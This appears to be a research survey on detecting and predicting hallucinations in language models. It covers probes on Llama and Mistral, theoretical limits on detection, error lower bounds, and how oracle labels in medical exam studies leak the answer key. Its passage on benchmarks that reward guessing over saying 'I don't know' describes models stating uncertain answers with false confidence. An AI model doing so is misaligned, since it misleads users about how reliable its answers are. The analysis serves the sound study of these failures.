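The researchers asked two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Llama answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly. To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the rest of the text and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", because the model had relied on what it had stored about that person. Llama made 1,406 associated errors, and the other 7,381 were "unassociated".

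They then measured how well various signals separated right answers from each type of error. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama. The first three signals come from classifiers trained on 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
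| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Person's popularity on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All six signals detect guesses well and associated errors poorly, and Mistral showed the same pattern. An overall score can hide this difference. Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors, so the AUROC of answer-token probability on all errors together would be about 0.16 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.86 = 0.80, even though the signal is no better than chance on associated errors.

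The problem is worse for well-known subjects. For the least popular people, 1% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular people, 14% were associated and 34% were unassociated, so associated errors made up about 29% of all errors. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, they will see more of the errors that are hard to detect.

Training the model to refuse questions ran into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of questions it had answered correctly. When they instead trained it to refuse questions that had led to associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

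Part of this result follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They defined associated errors as those that depend strongly on the person's name. Right answers also tend to depend on it, so the two groups were bound to be somewhat alike. The researchers acknowledge this for the attention measurements, but they point out that disrupting the hidden states, which they did not use for sorting, also affected both groups in similar ways. This check is hardly independent, though, because information from the name has to pass through those hidden states.

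An AUROC of 0.69 is also better than chance, so some signal remains. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) argues that hidden states encode whether an answer is true in two ways. When the model has the relevant knowledge, the signal comes mainly from information flowing from the question to the answer. When it doesn't, the signal comes mainly from patterns in the answer itself. Ashuach and colleagues also found a small private signal in factual recall, which suggests that models have some self-knowledge. The disagreement is mostly about how much signal remains, and there seems to be little for associated errors in these small models.

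### Hallucination as confident error

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors, meaning wrong information that a model gives without appropriate qualification. A wrong answer that begins "I'm not sure, but" would count as a hypothesis. They want a model's wording to match its internal confidence, which they define by how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again.

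| Internal confidence | Wording of the wrong answer | Hallucination? | Can low internal confidence reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Hedged | No | Yes, and the wording already does |
| Low | Confident | Yes | Yes |
| High | Confident | Yes, an "honest mistake" | No |

If models always worded their answers this way, every remaining hallucination would be a high-confidence answer, so low confidence could not reveal any of them. Yona and colleagues think that only giving models more knowledge can fix these errors. Current models also make errors of the middle kind, firmly stating an answer that they would change on a second try, and repeated sampling can still catch those. The new definition separates the errors that a confidence signal can catch from those it can't, without making any error harder to predict.

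Even when a confidence signal is informative, using it to remove errors can mean withholding many right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71, the same figures as in the example of 100 answers in the first section. To cut the error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers, which on 100 questions would leave 36 of 75. The simulation seems to count errors as a share of all questions, including those the model declines, so about five of the 41 answers given, or 12%, would still be wrong.

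With an AUROC of 0.85, the share of right answers lost falls to about 28%, and it drops below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Yona and colleagues find that published AUROCs on realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They conjecture that models may fundamentally lack the ability to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

That range describes models' own confidence signals, and other predictors may exceed it. The outside predictor trained on eight models' records reached 0.89 on Llama's answers to multiple-choice questions. Other researchers think that models represent truth internally and that better probes will find this representation. Yona and colleagues consider the search worthwhile but doubt that such a representation covers the vast number of rare facts.

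### A formal limit on detection

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether an automatic detector could succeed even with unlimited time and data. In their framework, the true statements form an unknown set K, which is one of a known list of candidate sets. G is the set of everything the model outputs, and the model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K.

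The detector receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether a particular statement is in G or in any of the candidate sets. After each new statement, it gives a verdict on whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if its verdict is always right from some point on, even if it never identifies that point.

Suppose the possible statements are "the bridge can carry 1 truck", "the bridge can carry 2 trucks" and so on. Either the bridge has a limit of n trucks and only the first n statements are true, or it has no limit and they are all true. The model asserts all of them, so it hallucinates if there is a limit.

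A detector that is given only true statements can't reliably settle this. An adversary can repeat "1 truck" until the detector reports that the model hallucinates, then repeat "2 trucks" until it does so again, and so on. If the detector never reports a hallucination while some number is being repeated, that number may be the bridge's limit, and the detector stays wrong. If it always does, the sequence eventually includes every number, so the bridge has no limit and the detector has been wrong infinitely many times. One statement labeled false, such as "the bridge can carry 8 trucks", would show at once that the model hallucinates.

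Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection from true statements alone is possible exactly when a learner could use those statements to work out which candidate set is the true one. This older problem, which E. Mark Gold studied in 1967, is called identification in the limit. The proof has two directions:

- A learner that can identify the true set can check the model's outputs against it.
- A learner that has a detector can run it on each candidate set as if that set were a model's output. The learner drops candidates that lack a true statement it has seen, and the detector flags those that contain false ones. The first candidate left is eventually the true set.

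Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that identification is possible only if each candidate set has a "tell-tale", a finite group of its members that is not fully contained in any candidate strictly inside that set. The set for the unlimited bridge has none, because any finite list of truck numbers also fits a bridge with a high enough limit. The same problem arises whenever the candidates include an infinite set and all of its finite subsets, and most rich collections fail in this or a similar way.

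Some collections meet the condition Karbasi and colleagues state, so detection is possible for them. In one such collection, each candidate consists of the multiples of a single number, and the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually equals that number. Although this collection meets the condition, Karbasi and colleagues use it to illustrate the impossibility result.

However, the detector succeeds for any list of candidates if it is given every possible statement labeled true or false, because it only has to wait for a statement labeled false that the model outputs. Since these labels eventually cover every statement, the proof doesn't show that a detector can learn from some errors to recognize others, as a practical predictor must.

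The impossibility result is also far from practice. It sets no limit on the amount of data, so a detector that becomes reliable only after a trillion examples counts as a success. The detector must also judge the whole model by whether it ever outputs a falsehood, so a predictor that caught 99% of wrong answers could still fail, although it would be extremely useful. The framework represents the model only as a set of outputs, which leaves out token probabilities and hidden states. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labeled errors a detector needs, whether it can work despite mistakes in the labels, and whether it could at least detect when falsehoods exceed a given density.

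### A lower bound on error rates

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, link the rate at which a model produces errors to the difficulty of telling valid statements from errors:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong after the first stage of training, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. err_iiv is the model's error rate on an "Is it valid?" test, in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are random errors. The test treats the model as calling a statement valid if the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The last term, δ, is a calibration gap, the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above this cut-off and their actual share of the training distribution.

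The proof bounds the model's probability of errors above the cut-off separately from its probability of errors at or below it. Because the test is half valid statements and half errors, 2 × err_iiv is the share of valid text at or below the cut-off plus the share of errors above it. The model gives each error above the cut-off a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the share of errors above it is no larger than their total probability. The model's total probability for statements at or below the cut-off is within δ of the training distribution's. Valid statements contribute at most |V|/|E| to that total, and errors make up the rest. Adding the two bounds gives the inequality.

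A question about a birthday with a fixed answer format has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the model misclassifies 10% of the test statements and δ is 0.01, its error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.01, or about 18%. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, a related result gives a way to estimate the bound from the training text. If 20% of the birthday facts in that text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

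The inequality limits how accurate a model can be, but it doesn't show that the model's errors are undetectable. Birthdays are a favorable case for detection. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong, so repeated sampling would have caught the problem. If a model guesses blindly among 365 dates, a predictor that recognizes the guess can reject it and be correct 364 times out of 365.

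The bound also applies only to models calibrated in this sense, as models tend to be after the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answers from a table and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never hallucinate.

The theory is of little use for false associations that a model learns from false text, because it assumes that the training text contains no errors. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. A misconception common in those documents would therefore count as a fact.

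### Grading that rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" always earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. Abstaining was also never the better strategy on the prosthodontics exam discussed later.

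They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is nine points, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right loses three points on average.

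A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Grading for accuracy does reward guessing, but the 2025 paper doesn't measure how much of models' guessing it causes. If it causes a lot, much of the confident wording in wrong answers is a product of training, and a predictor may still be able to detect the underlying uncertainty. That would help identify guesses, but not errors the model makes with high confidence.

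### Labeled errors and other outside information

If a model has learned that Obama was born in Chicago, the model may contain no sign that this is false. The correction has to come from an outside source that contradicts the claim or from answers that have been graded as wrong. If the model makes the same error every time, one graded answer can be enough to catch every repetition.

Labels are less useful for predicting new errors if the predictor has no other information. Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 labeled associated errors, and the best reached only 0.69. For a new person, the probes had only Llama's internal activity as evidence. A predictor also needs some knowledge of the subject, either its own or from a reference text.

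In *Reverse Probing*, Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026) used both labeled errors and a reference text. Their data were 100 discharge summaries written by doctors, in which two medical experts had marked statements that the hospital record didn't support. They ran each summary through a language model with and without the record, then trained a classifier to find the unsupported words from the model's probabilities and internal activity, along with features such as medical terms. With BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, the classifier's AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.72 for the best of eight methods adapted from other tasks.

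The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the labels from the benefit of the record, and a statement missing from the record may still be true. The model's internal activity carried useful information, since the classifier relied partly on it. But that activity predicted errors well only after people had supplied the record and labeled examples of errors.

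## How much perfect hallucination labels would help

No detector finds every hallucination, but researchers can estimate how much a perfect one would help by using the right answers to label hallucinations and giving those labels to a correctness predictor. *Predicting LLM Correctness in Prosthodontics Using Metadata and Hallucination Signals* (Susanto, Pranawiyana and colleagues, 2025) did this with an exam for dentists training in prosthodontics, the replacement of missing or damaged teeth. On one model's answers, the labels raised the predictor's accuracy from 78.6% to 89.8%. Predicting that every answer was correct would have been 73.5% accurate. A real detector would probably help less, because the program that made the labels could see an explanation of the right answer.

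### The prosthodontics experiment

The 2025 National Prosthodontics Resident Exam has 150 multiple-choice questions. Susanto and colleagues left out those that had images or were based on books, and kept the other 98. For each one, GPT-4o extracted a paragraph from the question's source that explains the correct answer. Two prosthodontics experts checked these reference explanations, and the researchers corrected the faulty ones by hand.

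The researchers then tested GPT-4o itself, an OpenAI model from 2024, and OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. Both are well behind current models. Each model answered every question five times under each of three prompts. The prompts asked for the answer alone, the answer followed by an explanation, or an explanation followed by the answer. The most common of the five answers counted as the final one.

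The practical predictor gets two numbers for each question, consistency and the log probability of the answer letter. Consistency takes only four values here, because with five answers and four options, at least two answers must match. In most cases OSS-120B assigned nearly all the probability to its chosen letter, and the log probability had almost no correlation with correctness unless the explanation came first.

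The oracle predictor also gets hallucination labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, compared each explanation with the reference and looked for three types of hallucination.

| Type | When the label applies |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic | The explanation contradicts the reference |
| Extrinsic | The explanation adds something that isn't in the reference and is essential to its argument |
| Logical | The explanation doesn't support the model's own answer |

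The researchers classed nonessential added details as benign and treated them the same as no hallucination. They gave the predictor the labels in two versions. The rate version is the share of the five explanations with each type of hallucination, and the majority version records only whether the type occurred in at least three of the five. They tested every predictor by leave-one-out cross-validation.

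### The results in questions

The table gives the number of correct predictions out of 98 questions. Counts are easier to judge here than percentages because each question is about 1.02 percentage points. In the "predicted labels" column, the predictor received guesses at the majority labels instead of the labels themselves.

| Model and prompt | Accept every answer | Practical predictor | With predicted labels | Oracle, rate | Oracle, majority |
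|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answer only | 73 | 77 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o, answer first | 75 | 73 | 77 | 84 | 83 |
| GPT-4o, explanation first | 73 | 78 | 79 | 77 | 81 |
| OSS-120B, answer only | 72 | 76 | – | – | – |
| OSS-120B, answer first | 72 | 77 | 78 | 83 | 88 |
| OSS-120B, explanation first | 71 | 78 | 78 | 87 | 88 |

The practical predictor's largest gain, which the paper reports as 7.14 points, is seven questions. When OSS-120B explained before answering, the predictor caught 14 of the 27 wrong answers but also rejected 7 right ones. Twenty-one tosses of a fair coin would split 14 to 7 or more unevenly about 19% of the time, and this was the best of six conditions. When GPT-4o answered before explaining, the predictor did worse than accepting every answer.

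The next table shows the details for OSS-120B answering first. The intervals use the same formula as in the first section.

| Predictor | Wrong answers caught (of 26) | Right answers rejected (of 72) | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 0 | 0 | 73.5% | 65% to 82% |
| Practical | 10 | 5 | 78.6% | 70% to 87% |
| Oracle, majority | 20 | 4 | 89.8% | 84% to 96% |

The practical predictor's gain of five questions could easily be luck, since 15 flips of a fair coin would split 10–5 or more unevenly about 30% of the time. The oracle's gain over accepting every answer is much harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a split of 20–4 or more uneven less than 0.2% of the time.

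The gap between the two predictors is harder to assess because the published totals don't show how far their mistakes overlapped. The oracle was correct on 11 more questions. If it was correct wherever the practical predictor was, then it alone was correct on 11 questions and the practical predictor alone on none. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 0.1% of the time. If their mistakes overlapped as little as the totals allow, the split is 21 to 10, and the probability is about 7%. The estimated shares of wrong answers caught are also imprecise, with intervals of 61% to 93% around the oracle's 77% and 20% to 57% around the practical predictor's 38%.

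### Why predicted labels added nothing

Since new questions have no reference explanations from which to derive hallucination labels, Susanto and colleagues trained a classifier to guess whether each type of hallucination occurred and a regressor to guess its rate. They then gave these guesses to the correctness predictor. In three of the four conditions, the guesses changed its number of correct predictions by at most one.

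This was to be expected, because the classifier and regressor had only consistency and log probability to work from. Call these two inputs X, and call the predicted label Z. Since Z is a function of X,

P(correct | X, Z) = P(correct | X)

The predicted label is computed from the two inputs, so it adds no information about the answer beyond what they already contain. At most, predicting the label first might help a simple predictor find a pattern in X that it would otherwise miss.

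The researchers suggest that the hallucination predictors did badly because hallucinations were rare, which encourages a classifier to answer "no" every time. Eight of the 12 classifiers found no hallucinations, but two of the others worked fairly well. When OSS-120B explained first, one identified contradictions with 67% accuracy, compared with 54% for always guessing the more common label, and the other identified harmful additions with 77% accuracy, compared with 69%. Adding their predictions did not change the correctness predictor's accuracy in that condition, and its AUROC barely moved, from 0.736 to 0.740 with predicted rates and 0.733 with predicted classes. So better guesses from the same two inputs probably would not have helped.

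The exception is GPT-4o answering first, where the AUROC rose from 0.484 to 0.763 with predicted rates and 0.710 with predicted classes. Susanto and colleagues attribute this to chance, but the leave-one-out leak from the first section may also have contributed. A hallucination predictor with no useful information outputs the training average, which is slightly lower when the held-out question has a hallucination. If the researchers produced the hallucination predictions with leave-one-out, the second predictor could have recovered the true label from this small difference. The leak would matter most where the regressors did worse than guessing the average, and this was the only condition in which all three did.

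The experiment is weak evidence about hallucination detectors in general, because the practical versions never used the explanation as input. A detector that used it would have new information, and one that used another model might too.

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, measured how much another model adds. They sampled ten answers to each question and had a small language model score how strongly each answer implied each of the others. Semantic entropy and similar methods turn this ten-by-ten table of scores into one number. They instead trained a neural network to predict from the whole table whether the answer was right. They call this network an oracle, but it used the correct answers only in training. When tested, it used only information that a user could have.

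Across three models and two question sets, the best existing method always performed nearly as well as the network. Better ways of using agreement among a model's own answers therefore seem unlikely to help much. However, the network's performance is only an approximate upper limit. The best method also varied across models and question sets, so a user who had to choose one in advance might do somewhat worse.

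Xue and colleagues then added a table comparing the model's answers with a second model's, which raised the ceiling. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, a practical version of the method gained up to about 0.10 in AUROC on two question sets and 0.07 on a third. Even a weaker second model could help. These models are old, and "hallucination" in this study means an answer that GPT-4 marked wrong. But the second model added a new source of information, which the predicted labels in the prosthodontics study lacked because they drew only on the two original inputs.

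### How the answer key gets into the labels

The oracle labels did contain new information, but some of it came from the answer key. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes the verdict of a language model that grades answers as

v = LLM(q, r, c)

where q is the question, r the reference answer and c the answer to be graded. In the prosthodontics study, r was a paragraph chosen to explain the correct option, and c included both the model's answer and its explanation. The judge could therefore often tell whether the answer was right before assessing any of the reasons.

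In an example from an earlier version of the paper by Susanto and colleagues, a question makes two false claims about zirconia, a ceramic used for dental crowns. The first is that treating zirconia with oxygen plasma bonds it more strongly to resin than blasting it with abrasive particles does. The second is that plasma leaves it weaker than blasting does. The model accepted the first claim. The reference explanation states that plasma gave a weaker bond and improved strength, so it already answers the question. The judge found that the model's explanation contradicted the reference about the bond, which shows only that the model's answer was wrong.

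The extrinsic label has the same problem. The model also wrote that plasma raises the surface energy of zirconia and doesn't roughen it. The judge called these details harmful because they were "crucial to supporting the Candidate's incorrect claim". But according to the reference, plasma barely altered the surface, so the detail about roughening was probably true. In another example, a model answered a question about dentures correctly and added a detail about balanced contact between the teeth, which the judge labeled benign. So similar unsupported details may get different labels depending on whether the answer is right.

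However, the labels reflect the quality of the explanation as well as the correctness of the answer. The published figures imply that when OSS-120B answered first, the judge found contradictions on 35 questions, though only 26 answers were wrong. So at least nine right answers had explanations that contradicted the reference in most runs. When the explanation came first, at least 18 did. The study therefore can't show how much of the gain came from information about the explanation and how much from information about the answer.

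In some studies, the hallucination labels only record whether an answer matches the answer key. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), the "hallucination oracle" is a language model that checks whether an answer agrees with the accepted one. A correctness predictor given accurate labels of this kind would always be right, but that would not show how useful it is to detect false explanations. Xue and colleagues similarly observe that if their second model always gave the true answer, agreement with it would be the probability of being correct. A judge given the reference explanation is close to that case.

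*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) found a different kind of dependence in models that write database queries. It compares a weaker test of whether a query is right, which runs it on the original database, with a stricter one that runs it on a set of databases. Each test was used to calculate four confidence scores based on whether repeated queries gave the same results. In all 16 comparisons, a score did better when the labels came from the test used to calculate it. Two scores based only on probabilities didn't show this pattern. The stricter test may also measure uncertainty better, so the pattern doesn't prove that sharing a test inflated the scores' measured performance, but an evaluation that uses the same test for scores and labels can't rule this out.

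### Why the result is not an upper bound

Susanto and colleagues describe the oracle's performance as an upper bound, but it isn't a true one. The best possible predictor would never do worse with extra information, because it could ignore it. Yet when GPT-4o explained first, the oracle with rates was correct on 77 questions, while the practical predictor was correct on 78, and on 79 with predicted labels.

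The two oracle versions also break the rule. The rates determine the majority labels, so a bound based on rates should be at least as high as one based on majority labels. But the majority version did better in three of the four conditions, including by five questions for OSS-120B answering first.

The likely reason is that the oracle is an ordinary predictor trained on 97 questions, and with five inputs instead of two, it has more chance to learn accidental patterns. Accuracy also depends on where the cut-off falls. The rate version that got one fewer question right still ranked answers better than the practical predictor, with an AUROC of 0.889 compared with 0.822. The oracle had the higher AUROC in every condition.

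So the 89.8% figure could overestimate or underestimate what perfect detection would achieve, because leakage from the key raises it while the judge's mistakes and the small training set lower it. The researchers cite a 1.3% hallucination rate for Gemini, but that rate comes from a general benchmark, so Gemini's error rate on these explanations is unknown. Since a wrong answer always comes with a false reason or a failure of logic, a perfect detector would reject every wrong answer, and its accuracy would depend only on how many right answers it also rejected.

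### What an imperfect detector would keep

Even if the oracle result were exactly right, a detector that makes mistakes could erase much of the gain. Suppose again that 72 answers are right and 26 are wrong. Suppose also that hallucinations appear in 90% of the explanations for wrong answers and 10% of those for right answers. The predictor rejects every answer whose explanation the detector flags.

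A perfect detector flags 23.4 wrong answers and 7.2 right ones on average. The predictor is then correct on 23.4 + 64.8 = 88.2 questions, or 90%, almost the same as the best oracle result.

Now suppose the detector finds 70% of hallucinations (its sensitivity, s) and correctly passes 90% of explanations without one (its specificity, c). The shares of answers it flags are:

- wrong answers: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64
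- right answers: 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.16

It rejects 16.6 wrong answers and 11.5 right ones, and accepts the other 60.5 right ones, so accuracy is (16.6 + 60.5)/98 = 79%. The practical predictor achieved about the same accuracy with consistency and log probability. The table shows how the result changes with the detector.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Accuracy |
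|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 23.4 | 7.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 100% | 16.4 | 5.0 | 85% |
| 100% | 90% | 23.7 | 13.7 | 84% |
| 70% | 90% | 16.6 | 11.5 | 79% |
| 70% | 80% | 16.9 | 18.0 | 72% |

Because right answers outnumber wrong ones, missing 30% of hallucinations lowers accuracy less than wrongly flagging 10% of sound explanations. At a sensitivity of 70%, the method does worse than accepting every answer once specificity falls below about 82%. A predictor that combined the flags with consistency could do better than these figures, since it wouldn't have to reject every flagged answer.

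The calculation can also run backward. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct the results of a flawed judge, using its sensitivity and specificity on a small sample that people have labeled. For hallucinations, the correction is

true share = (flagged share + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In this example, the correction gives (0.64 − 0.10)/0.60 = 0.90 for wrong answers and (0.16 − 0.10)/0.60 = 0.10 for right ones, which are the figures the example started with. A study could therefore estimate the value of perfect labels without having any. But the correction recovers only the averages and doesn't identify which labels are wrong. It also assumes that the detector makes mistakes at the same rates on right and wrong answers, which is probably not true of a judge that can see the reference explanation.

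### How accurate oracle labels are

The best recent check of such labels comes from medical summaries. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label whether each sentence of a summary was supported by the patient's record or other source. Two clinicians then independently labeled the summaries of 46 documents. The F1 score between GPT-5 and the clinicians was 0.97 for supported sentences on all three datasets.

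That figure is less impressive than it looks. About 95% of the sentences were supported, so calling every sentence supported would have scored about 0.97 to 0.98. For hallucinated sentences, the F1 between GPT-5 and the clinicians was only 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.44 to 0.80 between clinicians.

The published counts cover 772 sentences. GPT-5 found 23 of the 47 sentences that the first clinician marked as hallucinated and 19 of the 36 that the second marked, so its sensitivity was about 50%. It wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of the others. In the example above, a detector with 50% sensitivity and 97% specificity would give 80% accuracy. But those rates are for single sentences. If an explanation has five sentences and false flags are independent, about 14% of sound explanations would get at least one.

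A capable model given the full source missed about half of what clinicians marked, so labels from a language model are a poor substitute for perfect ones. Newer models may do better, and judging a summary against its source is a different task from judging a dental explanation.

Bedi and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong labels. Their system flags sentences for review and is designed to leave an unflagged hallucination in at most 15% of documents. With the original labels, 12.8% of the hospital discharge summaries in one dataset had an unflagged hallucination. When the researchers removed hallucination labels mainly from sentences that the flagging model also rated as sound, the figure rose to 27.1%. Labels are most misleading when the labeler and the detector make the same mistakes. The prosthodontics study avoided part of this problem by using a judge from a different company,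 although GPT-4o extracted the references for its own test.

### What counts as a hallucination

The value of perfect labels also depends on what counts as a hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues had people mark factual errors in 900 answers from three small models, then asked language models to do the same under different instructions. When told to flag anything that wasn't in a short reference answer, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 381 of the 499 answers that people considered sound. When told to flag only contradictions and false claims, it wrongly flagged 76, but the number of hallucinations it missed rose from four to 47. Claude Opus 4.7's false flags fell much less, from 84 to 54.

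The prosthodontics study reduced this problem by not counting benign additions. But a true and essential reason could still count as harmful if it was missing from the one-paragraph reference.

A label can also be too narrow. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 models on Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. A Claude Opus judge assigned one main cause to each of 253 wrong answers.

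| Main cause | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Gap in knowledge | 99 |
| Error in reasoning | 68 |
| Confusion between similar options | 36 |
| Dependence on an image | 21 |
| Misreading of the case | 13 |
| Flaw in the question or key | 12 |
| Hallucination | 4 |

A perfect detector of this last category would catch only 1.6% of the wrong answers. This is consistent with the prosthodontics result because the two studies use different categories. A false answer given because the model doesn't know a fact could count as a gap in knowledge in the Spanish audit, but would count as an intrinsic hallucination under Susanto and colleagues' categories. The audit also assigned each answer only one main cause, so answers with any of the other labels could also contain invented details.

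The audit is weak evidence about the causes. A second Claude judge agreed only moderately with the first, with a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. No clinician checked the labels.

The same judge found false statements in only two of 238 explanations (0.8%) for right answers by GPT-5.2. This rate matters a great deal for strong models, because most of their answers are right. GPT-5.2 was right on 94.8% of the Spanish questions. Suppose that 90% of its wrong answers came with hallucinations, as in the earlier example. If 10% of its right answers did too, rejecting every answer with a hallucinated explanation would give an accuracy of 90%, worse than the 94.8% from accepting every answer. If the judge's 0.8% is close to the truth, accuracy would be about 99%.

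Hallucination labels may also add less for newer models, whose stated confidence may already provide much of what the labels provided for GPT-4o and OSS-120B. GPT-5.2's stated confidence on the Spanish exams had an AUROC of about 0.87 to 0.90 without any hallucination labels, while the oracle predictors in the prosthodontics study scored 0.87 to 0.94. The comparison is loose because the exams differ.

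### Labels that would settle the question

A better experiment would use labels that don't depend on whether the answer is right. Researchers could split each explanation into separate claims and exclude any that only restate the chosen option. In the zirconia example, they would exclude the claim that plasma gives a stronger bond than blasting but keep the claim that plasma raises surface energy.

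They would then mix the claims from all the questions and give them to two clinicians, who would check each one against textbooks and published studies. The clinicians wouldn't see the question, the model's answer or the key. They would be instructed, as Valjakka and colleagues advise, not to mark a claim false merely because a source doesn't mention it. Two other people would judge whether the claims, if true, support the model's answer, without knowing whether that answer is right.

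Replacing the clinicians with a language model alone would be risky. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges without a reference tend to accept too many wrong answers, while judges with only a reference miss whatever the reference leaves out. Averaging several judges doesn't remove a mistake they all make.

Some true claims would still settle the question. That would be fine, because a user could look them up too, which makes them part of what fact-checking can offer. The aim is only to stop the labeler from using the answer to decide which claims are true.

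Researchers could also measure the leak in the existing prosthodontics data by varying what the labeler sees.

| What the labeler sees | What the predictor's gain would measure |
|---|---|
| The answer letter and the reference, but no explanation | How much the reference gives away |
| The answer, the explanation and the reference | The published oracle result |
| Separate claims and independent sources | The value of accurate fact-checking |
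| The explanation alone | What a detector could do without outside help |

If the labels made without any explanation helped as much as the published ones, the oracle result would show only that a judge who is given the correct answers can tell whether the model's answers are right. If they helped much less, the explanations must have contributed.

The experiment would need more than 98 questions. Suppose the independent labels improve accuracy by five percentage points, and the predictors with and without them make different predictions on 20% of questions. The experiment would need about 600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

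## Whether a right answer comes with a right explanation

Even a perfect correctness predictor would only show which answers are right. That is enough for someone who just needs the answer, but a medical student also learns from the explanation, and a doctor may apply the same reasoning to the next patient. Models gave right answers with faulty explanations in the earlier tests on invented people and hard physics questions. Several studies have looked for the same problem in medicine.

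### The Spanish residency exam

Medical graduates in Spain compete for training posts through a yearly multiple-choice exam called the MIR. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) gave 1,552 questions from eight years of the exam to four open models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B, which is Gemma with further medical training. All four can run on a single graphics card that a hospital could own. They are far weaker than today's leading models, but the three larger ones got 74% to 76% of the questions right. Gemma's score on the 2023 exam would have ranked it about 1,628th in the country, with 43 of 45 specialties still open.

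Physicians have published comments on many MIR questions, and the researchers used these as the standard for grading the models' reasons. Of these comments, 123 discuss at least two of the options. The researchers dropped 15 questions on which the physician disagreed with the answer key, which left 108. Each model stated whether to mark each option and gave a one-sentence reason. Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model, then compared each reason with the physician's and labeled it as the same, different but valid, or wrong. A reason counted as wrong if it was false, unsupported, irrelevant or too vague, or if it supported the wrong verdict.

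One question describes a former smoker with chronic lung disease whose fingertips have recently become swollen, a sign called clubbing. MedGemma correctly chose lung cancer, but it rejected pulmonary fibrosis on the grounds that fibrosis doesn't usually cause clubbing, when it is a classic cause. The physician rejected fibrosis because it wouldn't cause clubbing so suddenly.

The table shows how often a right answer came with at least one wrong reason for rejecting another option. The last column is the model's average confidence on these answers minus its average on right answers with sound reasons. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

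| Model | Right answers graded | With a wrong reason | Share (95% interval) | Difference in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60 | 23 | 38% (27% to 51%) | +0.020 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79 | 15 | 19% (12% to 29%) | +0.014 |
| MedGemma-27B | 72 | 11 | 15% (9% to 25%) | +0.005 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67 | 9 | 13% (7% to 24%) | −0.004 |

A reader could not have used confidence to find the answers with bad reasons. The only statistically significant difference was for Qwen3-14B, which was more confident when its reasons were bad. However, this was a hard test, because the models' confidence averaged 0.91 to 0.99 over the whole exam, which leaves little room for differences. Confidence was also measured in a separate run in which the models gave only the number of an option, and asking for reasons changed some of the answers. Gemma's accuracy on these 108 questions was 77% without reasons and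 62% with them. The confidence the models stated alongside their reasons didn't identify the bad ones either.

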